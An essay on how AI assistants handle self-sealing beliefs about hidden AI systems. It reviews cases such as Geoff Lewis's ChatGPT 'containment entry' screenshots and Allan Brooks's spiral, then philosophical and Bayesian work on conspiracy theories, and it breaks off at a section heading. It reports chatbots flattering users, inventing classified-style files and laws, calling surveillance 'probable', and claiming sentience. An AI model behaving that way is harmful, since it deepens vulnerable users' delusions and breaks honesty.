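# How AI Assistants Should Respond to Self-Sealing Narratives About Hidden AI Systems

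## Narratives about hidden AI systems

A hidden-AI narrative is a story in which an undisclosed AI system, or a concealed side of a known one, explains events in the world or in someone's life. Some people now develop these stories in conversation with an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The assistant helps build the story and is often a character in it. Many of these narratives are self-sealing, meaning that the person who holds one uses the story itself to explain away whatever seems to count against it. They treat a denial, a missing record or a friend's worry as another sign of concealment. AI companies do keep some systems and findings secret, so an assistant cannot treat every such story as fantasy.

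### Geoff Lewis and the "non-governmental system"

In July 2025 Geoff Lewis published a narrative of this sort on the social network X. Lewis is managing partner of the venture capital firm Bedrock and an early investor in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In a video dated 15 July, he described a "non-governmental system", invisible but operational, that he said had made him its main target over eight years. Wilkins quoted the video at length in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis*. Lewis said the system worked by isolating people and changing how others saw them. He said he saw signs of it in unanswered emails, investment talks that paused without explanation and the whispered concern of colleagues. He also said it had harmed more than 7,000 lives and ended twelve.

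Two days later Lewis posted screenshots from ChatGPT. In one prompt he had told it to return a "logged containment entry" about a "non-institutional semantic actor" and to confirm that the entry was sealed. The reply looked like a page from a classified file, with an entry number (RZ-43.112-KAPPA), a blacked-out access level and an actor called "Mirrorthread". Know Your Meme's *Geoff Lewis SCP Foundation Cyberpsychosis* (2025) reproduces the screenshots, in which other text identified Mirrorthread as Lewis and credited him with setting off a sealed event inside the model. Lewis wrote in his caption that he had mapped the system over years, and that over months GPT had "independently recognized and sealed the pattern".

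Many readers recognized the format from the SCP Foundation, a collaborative website of horror fiction whose entries imitate confidential reports on monsters and uncanny objects, complete with redactions and containment procedures. Wilkins passed on one theory, that ChatGPT had learned the style from SCP stories in its training text and was reproducing it in its responses to Lewis. The resemblance is obvious, and this explanation for it is a good inference rather than an established fact.

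Other reactions were mostly worried. The podcast hosts Jason Calacanis and Alex Wilhelm wondered whether they were watching performance art and hoped Lewis's friends would help him if it wasn't. Austen Allred, who runs a training programme for engineers, told him that models of this type make connections to things that are not real. Some commentators gave him psychiatric labels from a distance, though a video and some screenshots are no basis for a diagnosis. Lewis did not answer Futurism, the magazine that carried Wilkins's article. Tangermann's *It Doesn't Take Much Conversation for ChatGPT to Suck Users Into Bizarre...* quotes his last posts, in which he wrote that people who could not control "it" had called it insanity, drugs or delusion, and that this had "always been the move". The video had already described a system that makes its target look unstable, so anyone who voiced concern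 was doing what the story predicted.

ChatGPT may not have given Lewis the belief. He says he had been mapping the system for years before GPT recognised anything. The screenshots show ChatGPT adding official-looking detail to a story Lewis brought to it.

### Four kinds of story

Hidden-AI narratives fall into four rough kinds by content, though many people combine them.

The most ordinary narrative is that a company is concealing a stronger model. "AGI has been achieved internally" began as a cryptic post by an account called Jimmy Apples. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system able to do any intellectual task that a human can.) The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* recounts how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the sentence on Reddit a week later and then edited his comment to say that he was joking. The rumour returned in January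 2025, after fans read hints into teasers by OpenAI employees, and Altman wrote that the company had not built AGI (Fortune, 2025). Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes some people who, by August 2026, were using numerology to guess when OpenAI would release its Astra model, and hobbyists who find traces of unreleased products by reverse engineering. Any company has a model before it sells it, so a weak version of this story is nearly always true. Claims about how much stronger the hidden model is, and why the company is holding it back, are more doubtful.

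In another kind of narrative, a hidden system manipulates people. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) includes a script for testing assistants in which the user suspects that devices are manipulating nearly everyone, then asks whether other people's failure to notice is deliberate. The idea of a machine that manipulates people from afar is older than computing. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) cite a 1919 psychiatric work on the "influencing machine", whose parts included invisible wires running to the patient's bed.

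An assistant can also be the one to introduce the hidden watcher. Over three weeks in May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, came to believe with ChatGPT's encouragement that he had invented a new mathematics that could break standard encryption. He warned government agencies and security companies, but they did not react. When he grew suspicious, ChatGPT wrote that surveillance of him by a national security agency was now "probable". Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) observe in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* that this offered an explanation for why the truth of his findings was not reaching the public. The supposed watcher was an agency rather than an AI, but the reasoning is the same as in the hidden-AI stories, because both treat silence as a sign of being watched.

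Other narratives involve a conscious AI imprisoned behind the assistant. Gold reports in *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion* that James, a technology worker in New York State who gave only his middle name, spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement in order to "free the digital God from its prison". He began the project because he was shocked that ChatGPT remembered their earlier chats without prompting. He did not know that OpenAI had extended the product's memory. A lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that Joe Ceccanti came to believe that ChatGPT was a being named SEL whom he could free from "her box". Similar plots already existed in fiction, such as an SCP entry about a 1978 home computer that has become sentient, hates its keepers and sits in a double-locked room away from any telephone line.

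Assistants have directly encouraged this kind of belief. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and found that the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. A language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with human labellers nearly as well as they agreed with one another. Because the researchers sought out users who reported harm, the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

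Finally, there are stories in which an AI has chosen the user. Michael Lines sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT led him to believe that he was Jesus and later that ChatGPT was God. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes the logs he relies on, but no court has ruled on them. The scripted user in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* gradually develops a milder version of this story. Having decided that nobody else sees the pattern, the user asks whether this assistant is more aware than other algorithms, then whether it is a "special version", and eventually suggests that it is trapped in the role of misleading people. These few messages combine stories about manipulation, a chosen user and a trapped AI, which gives some idea of how easily one kind of story leads to another.

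### How an assistant produces a reply

An AI assistant is built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the model receives the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and, in many products, notes from earlier chats or web search results. It calculates how probable each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The model may have learned many facts in training, but this procedure produces fluent text whether or not the text is based on fact. It also gives the model no access to the company's confidential files unless someone has put them in its training data or in the text it receives.

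The conversation so far therefore strongly influences what comes next. Roine and colleagues trace this influence through a dialogue between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Roose asked who had trained it, and it gave the names Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names from textbook examples. He asked for surnames and got them. When he said he could not find these people on the companies' websites, the chatbot replied that the names were false and that its trainers did not want it to know too much about them. It had not mentioned any secrecy until Roose's suspicion entered the text and made a story of concealment a likely continuation. Much later, after the chatbot had declared its love for him, he asked for help buying a rake, and it went back to writing like a search engine.

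Tangermann reported that an X user called David RSD ran a small test of Lewis's material on ChatGPT. When he asked about the entry number from the screenshots, ChatGPT answered that no publicly known archive had that designation and suggested an internet hoax as one possibility. After he pasted in several of Lewis's posts and one of his prompts, it produced a sealed entry of its own that included a "threat origin" and cited an apparently non-existent law forbidding disclosure. When he turned sceptical, it called the entry a "generated hypothetical reconstruction" with no institutional data behind it. One man's logs are weak evidence of how often this happens, but in them the same assistant gave three incompatible accounts of the same file as the conversation changed.

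Users have little to help them tell which account to trust. The forum essay *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* points out that a model with no search tool may still write what looks like a search, with an invented link and quotation. A model can imitate a database entry with no more difficulty. Someone used to ordinary software, where a record on the screen usually means a record in storage, could easily believe the model had retrieved a real entry.

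A model trained only to predict text would continue any text in any voice. To turn it into an assistant, companies train it further on human judgments. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant so that the second model scores its replies higher. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Gold that the systems learn to give responses "that people judge to be good", and that ordinary users' reactions can also enter the process. People like agreement and praise, and if raters prefer pleasant replies to correct but unwelcome ones even slightly more often than they should, training pushes the model the same way. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user whatever the evidence.

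OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in spring 2025 because it was sycophantic, and partly blamed its use of user feedback in training. Roine and colleagues go further and argue that chatbots have learned to use familiar story templates because these keep people talking. They base this on a close reading of transcripts, so it is an interpretation of the output rather than a finding about training. They may be right, but training on user approval would explain most of the same behaviour. OpenAI reportedly reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, after Lewis had posted his screenshots and Brooks's three weeks of chatbot conversations had ended.

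### Conspiracies, priors and likelihood ratios

In everyday speech, calling something a conspiracy theory suggests that it is false, but philosophers mostly prefer a neutral sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that features a conspiracy among a group of agents as a central ingredient. The philosopher Dentith requires a group of conspirators, secrecy and a shared goal. Watergate meets these conditions, as would a laboratory whose managers hide a dangerous incident, and even a surprise party. A lone machine intelligence would meet them only if somebody was helping to conceal it.

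The neutral definition leaves open how much suspicion conspiracy theories deserve. Generalists hold that a theory should lose credibility just for being a conspiracy theory, while particularists want to judge each one on its own evidence. They disagree partly about the prior probability, which is how probable a claim is before a given piece of evidence comes in. Dentith thinks people usually set it too low for conspiracies because they underestimate how often conspiracies have happened.

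The evidence then has a strength of its own, the likelihood ratio: how probable the observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. With the prior expressed as odds, the rule is a multiplication:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Someone might give a 2 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 49, to the rumour that a company has secretly built AGI. An employee then posts a cryptic teaser. Staff tease ordinary products too, so such a post might have a 60 percent chance of appearing if the rumour is true and a 30 percent chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the odds to 2 to 49, a probability of slightly under 4 percent. These numbers are made up, but it is common for a teaser to fit a rumour and roughly double its probability while the rumour remains very unlikely.

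An observation that is equally probable whether or not a hidden system exists has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's belief in the system. Lewis's sealed file has a ratio close to 1, because ChatGPT would probably have written such a file for anyone who asked in that style. David RSD obtained a similar one, and Futurism's staff easily got "containment logs" in tests. Lewis took the reply as independent recognition, but his own prompt had supplied the containment, the sealing and the semantic actor.

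### Mara's three claims

Imagine a user called Mara. She is invented, and does not stand for any of the people above. She talks to an assistant most evenings, and over some months she has come to believe three things:

- The stronger-model claim: a laboratory has a stronger model than the one it sells.
- The escape claim: one of the laboratory's models has acted outside its test environment, and the company is hiding this.
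- The steering claim: a hidden intelligence steers her news feed and signals to her through the assistant, whose denials prove it.

Mara tells these as a single story, but an assistant should assess each claim separately. An assistant that rejects the whole story denies the stronger-model claim, which is probably true because developers build models before releasing them, while one that accepts the whole story also endorses the steering claim.

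The escape claim combines two claims that evidence can affect differently. If the company published a report on such an incident, the report would strongly support Mara's belief that the incident happened and count against her belief that the company is hiding it. She is entitled to ask how much laboratories conceal, which is at least partly documented.

The steering claim also has some ordinary truth to it, since software that Mara cannot inspect does choose what appears in most news feeds. That software responds to what she clicks on, so if she has been reading about hidden AI for months, a headline that echoes last night's conversation is quite likely to appear even if nobody is signalling to her. The headline's likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Mara has, however, decided what the assistant's denials mean before she hears them. Philosophers disagree about when such a habit makes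 a belief self-sealing in a way that should count against it. Psychiatry calls a fixed belief that does not yield to conflicting evidence a delusion, but the details given so far are not enough to tell whether Mara has one.

Even if Mara is right that the laboratory has an unreleased model, this is little evidence that someone is signalling to her through her news feed. A company is about as likely to have such a model whether or not anyone is signalling to her.

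## What makes a belief self-sealing

Mara takes the assistant's denials as proof that a hidden intelligence is signalling to her through it. A confession would have convinced her as well, so no answer from the assistant could have counted against her belief. Philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what is wrong with this reasoning, though it looks obviously mistaken. People who are hiding something also deny it, so an investigator who dropped every suspicion at the first denial would miss them.

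### Why a conspiracy excuses some missing evidence

Counterevidence is an observation that is more likely if a belief is false than if it is true. In most fields, people can look for it without anyone interfering. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, pointed out that conspiracy theorists are investigating people who are trying to mislead them. Neutrinos are hard to detect, but conspirators actively avoid detection and may destroy records or plant false ones. Anyone who suspects a conspiracy should therefore expect some of the evidence to be misleading, and can explain almost any counterevidence as part of the cover-up.

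Critics often complain that conspiracy theories are unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show them to be false. Keeley thinks it is fair to demand falsifiability in natural science, but not where powerful people may be interfering with the inquiry. His main example is Watergate. After burglars broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in 1972, Richard Nixon's administration denied involvement and obstructed the investigations. Someone who insisted on strict falsifiability would have rejected the theory of a White House conspiracy while it was still unproven, and might never have learned that it was true. Keeley makes the same point about the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed money to rebels in Nicaragua.

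Keeley also tried listing the features of conspiracy theories that people should not believe. Such theories contradict an official account, attribute bad intentions to the conspirators, connect events that seem unrelated, and concern closely guarded secrets. They also rely on what he calls errant data, the loose ends that the official account leaves unexplained or that contradict it. The theories about Watergate and Iran-Contra have all of these features, so the list does not separate bad theories from good ones. Keeley does think people make too much of loose ends. Some of the data about any event are wrong, so even a true account would not fit all of them.

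His own objection is that a failing theory requires too much distrust. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, some people suspected that agents of one federal bureau had known of the plot, failed to stop it and then hidden their failure. The FBI investigated and reported nothing of the kind, so believers had to add the FBI to the conspiracy, and then the journalists who, under the theory, must have found the truth and kept quiet. People depend on institutions like these for most of what they know about the world, so a believer who keeps distrusting them eventually has no grounds for believing much of anything, including the theory.

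Keeley doesn't say how many institutions a believer must discard before a theory becomes unreasonable, and it is hard to see how he could. But his objection applies more strongly to a hidden-AI narrative the more institutions it requires people to distrust. Mara can distrust a laboratory's press office without assuming much. To distrust the laboratory, its auditors, its former employees and its competitors, she would have to suppose that people with very different interests are keeping the same secret.

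### Napolitano's argument

Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, thinks this concedes too much. She proposes using "conspiracy theory" for a way of holding a belief. People have a conspiracy theory, in her sense, if they believe in a conspiracy and treat the conspiracy itself as a reason to dismiss any counterevidence they could meet in normal circumstances. (Normal circumstances exclude things like time travel and omniscient oracles.) She calls such a belief self-insulated. Someone who believes that drug companies are hiding the power of acupuncture, but begins to doubt it when acupuncture fails to cure their flu, believes in a conspiracy without having a conspiracy theory by this definition.

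She concludes that conspiracy theories, so defined, are always irrational. Her argument has six steps:

1. A self-insulated belief keeps the same probability whatever counterevidence arrives. In symbols, P(C | E) = P(C), where C is the conspiracy, E is any counterevidence the person might meet, and P(C | E) is the probability of C given E.
2. A rational person's belief can stay fixed in this way only if the person is already certain, or if E is equally probable whether or not the belief is true.
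3. Nobody can rationally be certain that a conspiracy exists, since this is a claim about what happened in the world.
4. Every piece of counterevidence can be equally probable either way only if the theory is too general to make specific predictions.
5. A theory as general as that explains very little, and nobody has good grounds for believing it.
6. A more specific theory makes predictions that can fail. Someone who rewrites it after each failure is making ad hoc changes, which serve only to save the theory.

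Napolitano illustrates the difference between general and specific theories with the attacks of 11 September 2001. A general theory might be only that some group was behind the attacks and is hiding the truth. It can survive if investigators find no explosives, because they may have lied or the towers may have fallen in some other way. A specific theory might be that officials planted a particular explosive in the steel beams. That explosive should have left plenty of residue, so a report of too little residue counts against the theory. Mara's steering claim is general. She has not said which system is steering her news feed, who runs it or what its purpose is, so it is hard to think of a headline that would conflict with her belief.

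One objection is that people mostly learn about conspiracies from others, whom they sometimes have good reason to distrust. In reply, Napolitano imagines a woman, Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are concealing it. If Anna already had independent reasons to distrust doctors, scientists and the press, she could rationally ignore what they tell her. Her belief would not be self-insulated, because her distrust would not come from her belief in the conspiracy. But if she began to distrust a particular doctor only when he contradicted her, and decided that the conspirators must have influenced him, she would be using the belief to discredit the evidence against it. This distinction is probably the most useful thing in the paper for anyone who has to talk with a believer, because they can ask whether the believer distrusted a source before it contradicted the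 belief.

Conspirators can also read what people say about them and change their behaviour, so a theory's predictions may fail even though the theory is true. Napolitano accepts this but points out that conspirators cannot change who took part in a past event or how they carried it out. If they could interfere with every test, she thinks people should suspend judgment.

### Many plots for the same evidence

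Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, reaches a similar conclusion by showing how easy it is to construct a conspiracy theory about any event. The theorist treats the official account as a cover story, collects details it leaves unexplained, and finds somebody who benefited. The theorist then explains missing evidence as concealment and contrary evidence as fabrication, and accuses anyone who objects of being part of the conspiracy or having been fooled by it.

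This recipe doesn't point to one particular culprit. In a 2013 Gallup poll that Boudry cites, 61 percent of Americans said that Lee Harvey Oswald had not acted alone in killing President Kennedy. Asked who was behind it, 13 percent named the Mafia, 13 percent the federal government and 7 percent the CIA, while smaller groups named Cuba, the Soviet Union or Kennedy's vice-president. Any of these parties could have planted the evidence against another, so believers can't rule any of them out. Mara can't rule out suspects either. The headline that echoed her conversation could be the work of one company's secret model, a rival's, a government's, or a system that has escaped from all of them.

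According to Boudry, real conspiracies tend to leave many separate traces. Conspirators have to remove every one, while an investigator may need only a few. In Watergate, independent lines of evidence pointed to the same people. If a long search finds no such evidence, the believer can accept that this counts against the theory or claim that the investigators are part of the plot. But a bigger plot should leave more traces, so their absence becomes harder to explain, and the believer needs still more conspirators or cleverer ones. Boudry would reject a theory once only conspirators of almost superhuman intelligence and power could save it. He allows that missing evidence means less in a dictatorship, where officials can silence witnesses, than in an open society.

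In an ordinary conspiracy theory, the plotters become superhuman gradually, as believers answer objections, but a secret superintelligence is superhuman from the start. *On Epistemic Black Holes* (Boudry and Hofhuis, 2023) describes belief systems that posit intelligent agents who deliberately evade detection, and that therefore predict a lack of evidence for their own claims. Mara's steering claim fits this description closely. A very capable AI system is not an absurd idea, but her claim requires one so capable that it never leaves a trace, and anything she might observe is compatible with such a system.

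Boudry goes too far, though, when he suggests that rival plots explain the evidence equally well and that this makes it nearly impossible to choose between them. Two theories can both fit a headline even though one needs far more unlikely assumptions. If the headline is equally probable under both, the theory that was more probable beforehand remains more probable. His argument does show that fitting the evidence is very weak support for a theory when it is so easy to invent others that also fit.

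### Everyone protects some beliefs

In *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, Duetz (2022) objects to Napolitano's definition using the example of Koos, a man modelled on a real former believer in QAnon, the theory that Donald Trump is fighting a secret regime of child abusers. Koos spends two years explaining away whatever conflicts with the theory before he begins to notice inconsistencies and his conviction weakens. Because he eventually responds to evidence, Napolitano's definition implies that he never has a conspiracy theory, even though he believes in QAnon for two years. Duetz concludes that Napolitano mistakes a fault in certain believers for a feature of theories. A definition that leaves out people like Koos also makes it harder to study what changed their minds.

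Napolitano says she is revising the ordinary term, so she could accept some odd results. Both sides agree that self-insulation depends on how a person holds a belief, so nobody can detect it from the claim alone. For an assistant, this matters more than the choice of word. Two users might type the same sentence about a hidden model, and only one of them might be beyond persuasion.

A more serious difficulty comes from the philosophy of science. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine argued that nobody tests a theory by itself. A prediction also depends on auxiliary hypotheses, such as the assumptions that the instruments work and the records are accurate. When the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions must be wrong, but the failure does not show which. A determined person can therefore keep any theory indefinitely by giving up other assumptions. In a conference talk, Clarke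 (2026) raised this as a problem for Napolitano. Claims that the evidence is a cover-up, or that a critic belongs to the conspiracy, are also auxiliary hypotheses, so Napolitano needs to say how they differ from the ones scientists use every day.

Clarke suggested one answer in 2002, drawn from Imre Lakatos, and Napolitano is sympathetic to it. Lakatos thought of a scientific research programme as a core theory surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses. A programme progresses when changes to the auxiliaries lead to new predictions that succeed. It degenerates when its supporters make changes only to absorb failures. This seems like the right sort of distinction, but neither Lakatos nor Clarke established how long a programme must degenerate before people should abandon it.

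Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, use probability theory to work out who or what should take the blame for a failed prediction. Let h be the core belief and a the auxiliary hypothesis, and suppose that an observation shows only that h and a are not both true. Then

P(h | observation) = P(h) × [1 − P(a | h)] / [1 − P(a | h) × P(h)]

Suppose a laboratory announces that none of its models has ever acted outside its test environment. Let h be the belief that one of them has, and let a be the assumption that the laboratory's statements on this subject are true. Given the announcement, h and a cannot both be right. A member of the public might have given h a probability of 10 percent and a one of 90 percent, treating them as independent. On the formula, h falls to about 1 percent and a to 89 percent. An engineer who has seen some worrying logs might have started with 80 percent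 for h and 50 percent for a. For her, h falls only to 67 percent, while a falls to about 17 percent, so she now thinks the laboratory is probably lying. She has followed the same rule as the member of the public, though to an outsider she may look like someone who explains away denials.

The formula also shows that contrary evidence lowers confidence even in a protected belief, since the engineer is less confident in h than she was. It doesn't show whether her initial 80 percent was justified. The arithmetic is the same whether she got that figure from the logs, which would justify it, or from months of conversation with a chatbot that agreed with her, which would give it little support. Gershman (2019) makes the related point that people in general can be rational in resisting disconfirmation if they start with a strong belief in the central hypothesis and a readiness to posit auxiliaries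 that would explain the anomalies.

Poth and Dolega borrow a distinction between glorious and desperate rescues to explain when it is reasonable to save a theory in this way. In one glorious rescue, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravitation even though it gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. They instead gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, looked for an eighth, and found Neptune. Poth and Dolega also count Watergate as a glorious rescue, because investigators gave up the assumption that the administration was trustworthy and the Oval Office tapes later showed they were right. In a desperate rescue, the theory was improbable to begin with and the new assumption does nothing except save it. The difference is one of degree, and people often cannot tell at the time which kind of rescue they are attempting. The belief that the CIA was involved in the American crack epidemic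 is still hard to classify. Poth and Dolega conclude that some conspiracy beliefs are irrational because the people who hold them fail to settle, over the long run, on a stable and well-confirmed set of beliefs.

Particularists have a broader complaint, which is that critics use "self-sealing" in three senses without keeping them apart:

- A belief may resist counterevidence to some degree in practice. This is weak self-sealing, and almost everybody's firm beliefs are like this.
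- A belief may resist all counterevidence in practice. This is strong self-sealing.
- A theory may be such that somebody could always think of a way to rescue it. Given the Duhem-Quine thesis, this is true of every theory.

Only strong self-sealing justifies rejecting a belief without further inquiry. Weak self-sealing is sometimes reasonable. For example, one of the doctors who performed Kennedy's autopsy burned the first draft of his notes, so it is reasonable to wonder how reliable the surviving version is. Critics often show that believers are stubborn, or that a theory could in principle be defended indefinitely, and then write as though they had shown that no evidence would change believers' minds. Their support for this last claim is mostly anecdotal, and experiments in which believers change their minds after talking to an AI suggest that it is false of many people.

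### What remains of Napolitano's argument

It follows from probability theory that evidence can leave a belief unchanged only if the believer is already certain or the evidence is irrelevant, and none of these objections affects this step. It also seems right that nobody should be completely certain of a conspiracy. The claim about generality needs a small addition, which Napolitano makes herself: a theory about all-powerful conspirators can also be immune to all counterevidence, and it is just as useless for making predictions.

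The weakest part of her account is its treatment of ad hoc changes. Boudry, who shares her suspicion of conspiracy theories, denies that a cover-up is an ad hoc assumption, because anyone who posits conspirators should expect them to hide things. Poth and Dolega show that a person may rationally give up an auxiliary hypothesis to keep a belief that was well supported. So a change made in response to counterevidence is not automatically a fault, but it becomes one when the person ignores how much the change lowers the probability of their overall view, or makes such changes without limit.

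The case of Koos makes her definition hard to defend as a definition of "conspiracy theory", but it works well enough as a definition of strongly self-sealing belief in a conspiracy. With those changes, her conclusion that a strongly self-sealing belief about the world is irrational still stands. But anyone who applies it to Mara has to show that she holds her belief in that way.

This is roughly the particularist view, which Pigden, Dentith and Clarke (2026) describe as dominant among philosophers. Generalists still defend their position. Noordhof (2025), in *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories*, identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. *Genuine Generalism* (2025) proposes that conspiracy theories are, by definition, theories undermined by the testimony of people better placed to know. That proposal is awkward for claims about AI companies,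 because the people best placed to know often work for the company under suspicion.

Boudry also argues for being suspicious of conspiracy theories before looking at the evidence. Major events attract them whether or not a conspiracy took place, so a theory's existence has a likelihood ratio of about 1. He is right, and the same is true of rumours about secret models, but a ratio of 1 is no reason to lower a theory's probability either.

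In practice the two sides are closer than their names suggest. Boudry accepts that some conspiracies are real and that people can rationally believe in them. Dentith, a leading particularist, accepts in *Suspicious conspiracy theories* (2022) that some theories deserve suspicion. One warning sign is that a theory has persisted for years without gaining any evidence. Another is that nobody has talked, even though conspirators would have had much to gain and little to lose by doing so. Dentith thinks such signs justify only a weak suspicion, which is a reason to investigate other things first when time is short but doesn't show that the theory is false. Watergate, a real conspiracy, might have looked like a poorly supported theory for quite a while. It seems sensible for an assistant to treat warning signs the same way, as a reason to ask questions but not to refuse to look at what the user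 has found.

### An audit and its possible results

There is one rule that a believer cannot escape by appealing to a cover-up. Before someone looks at a piece of evidence, their present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they would have after each possible result, weighted by how probable they think each result is. For a claim H and a test that either gives result E or does not:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

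This holds because the first product is the probability that H is true and E occurs, the second is the probability that H is true and E does not occur, and together they cover every way H could be true.

Mara's escape claim is that a laboratory is hiding an incident in which a model acted outside its test environment. Suppose she gives this a probability of 10 percent, and outside auditors are about to inspect the laboratory's records. If the claim is true, there is still a 20 percent chance of a clean report, because the auditors might miss the incident or the company might deceive them. If it is false, the chance is 95 percent rather than 100, because auditors sometimes raise false alarms.

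Among 1,000 laboratories in this position, 100 are hiding an incident. Of those, 20 get a clean report and 80 a bad one. Of the 900 with nothing to hide, 855 get a clean report and 45 a bad one. Only 20 of the 875 clean reports are for laboratories hiding an incident, so a clean report should lower Mara's belief from 10 percent to about 2.3 percent. Of the 125 bad reports, 80 are for laboratories hiding an incident, so a bad report should raise her belief to 64 percent. The average of 2.3 and 64, weighted by the probability of each report, is 10, as the rule requires. The small fall balances the large rise because a clean report is much more likely than a bad one.

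Suppose the report is clean, and Mara replies that the company must have fooled the auditors. For simplicity, assume that an honest and complete audit would always have found the incident, so the 20 guilty laboratories with clean reports are exactly the ones that fooled their auditors. Before the audit, the probability that the company was hiding an incident and would fool the auditors was 2 percent. Afterwards it is 2.3 percent, so Mara is right that her cover-up story has become slightly more probable. But the probability that the company is hiding an incident at all has dropped from 10 percent to the same 2.3 percent, because the clean report has eliminated the other 80 guilty laboratories. Her suspicion now requires a cover-up, and that version was always less probable than the suspicion alone.

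This may be why a self-sealing belief can feel so well supported to the people who hold it. They notice that the version that predicted the clean report was right, but not how much of the belief's probability had come from the other versions.

Mara could avoid the fall if she had decided beforehand that the company was very likely to deceive the auditors. But the rule then takes something away from her:

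| What Mara expects before the audit | Chance of a clean report if she is right | Chance if she is wrong | Her belief after a clean report | Her belief after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The audit is fairly reliable | 0.20 | 0.95 | 2.3% | 64% |
| The audit is uninformative | 0.95 | 0.95 | 10% | 10% |
| A guilty company always gets a clean report | 1.00 | 0.95 | 10.5% | 0% |

If she thinks the audit is uninformative, neither a clean report nor a bad one changes her belief. If she thinks a guilty company would always arrange a clean report, then a clean report supports her claim very slightly, and a bad one refutes it. Both reports can't confirm the claim, whatever she expects, because 10 cannot be the average of two numbers that are both greater than 10. For the same reason, a test cannot support a strongly self-sealing belief if no result of that test could lower it.

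Keeley wrote that counterevidence can and ought to be taken as supporting a conspiracy theory. Napolitano replied that she found this hard to make sense of, and the rule supports her objection. An observation that supports the theory isn't counterevidence, even if it first appears to be. For example, the auditors might report that the company refused to hand over half its records, which could reasonably make Mara more suspicious even if they found nothing wrong in the other half. Refusal is then a third possible result, and if it would raise her belief, at least one of the other results must lower it.

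Mara's view of the assistant breaks the rule. If a denial makes her more confident that a hidden intelligence is steering her, an admission would have to make her less confident, but it clearly wouldn't. Geoff Lewis seems to have reasoned the same way, counting both ChatGPT's agreement and other people's disbelief as support for his story. People can treat opposite results as support when they decide what a result means only after seeing it. This is much harder for someone who writes down beforehand what each result would mean.

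### Signs that appear in conversation

An assistant can't see the probabilities a user assigns, only what the user writes, so it needs signs of a self-sealing belief that don't simply pick out everyone who doubts an official account. One way to check a sign is to apply it to two people in 1973. The first is an investigator who correctly suspects that the White House is covering up its part in the Watergate break-in. The second is a Nixon loyalist who accepts the official denials and won't hear anything against them.

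The most telling sign of a self-sealing belief is that the person cannot name, in advance, any result that would count against it. The investigator could have named one, because Nixon had recorded conversations in his office and the tapes might have contradicted the witnesses who accused him. A dogmatic loyalist could not have, because he would have called a damaging tape a forgery or found an innocent meaning for it. By this test, the official account was self-sealing and the true conspiracy theory was not. But a person may also fail to name a result because they have never thought about the question, so an assistant should ask it in a friendly way, give them time, and perhaps offer a suggestion or two. The result also has to be obtainable. If Mara says she would change her mind once the company let her read every file on its servers, her answer doesn't count, because she couldn't get that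 access in normal circumstances.

Another sign is a plot that widens with every objection because believers add people to protect the story. The investigator's account of Watergate also widened, from a few burglars to the president's staff and then to the president, but investigators added people because testimony, records and finally the tapes implicated them. The loyalist's story, by contrast, widens to meet objections. Boudry mentions a theory that Nixon was innocent and that his enemies staged the break-in and the cover-up to remove him from office, which turns a defence of the official denials into a much larger conspiracy theory. When Mara adds the auditors to her plot, the assistant can ask what connects them to it besides their clean report.

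The remaining sign is that the believer comes to see critics as participants in the conspiracy. Taken alone, this sign is the least reliable, because in a real conspiracy some critics are participants. The officials who dismissed the Watergate story were protecting themselves, and the investigator was right to think so. Napolitano's question about Anna helps distinguish the investigator from the loyalist. The investigator had grounds for distrusting the White House that did not depend on its denials, including its obvious interest in the outcome. The loyalist may have had no complaint about a newspaper or a judge until they turned against Nixon.

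People who trust official accounts can show these signs too. *Contrarianism conspiracy theories and epistemic forgeries* (2025) argues for judging official explanations case by case as well, partly because people can fabricate the appearance of official backing and deceive experts with it. Lewis's sealed file shows how easy it has become to create that appearance, even if nobody in that case intended a forgery. A user who believes every statement an AI company makes and dismisses each former employee with a complaint as bitter or paid by a competitor shows the same signs as the loyalist.

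In Mara's case, the answers could differ from one critic to the next. She had reason to be wary of the laboratory's assistant before it denied anything, because the laboratory built it and has an interest in what it tells her. But if her only reason for deciding that her sister works for the hidden intelligence is that her sister said she was worried, Mara is using the belief to discredit the evidence against it.

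## What is really hidden, and what an assistant's denial is worth

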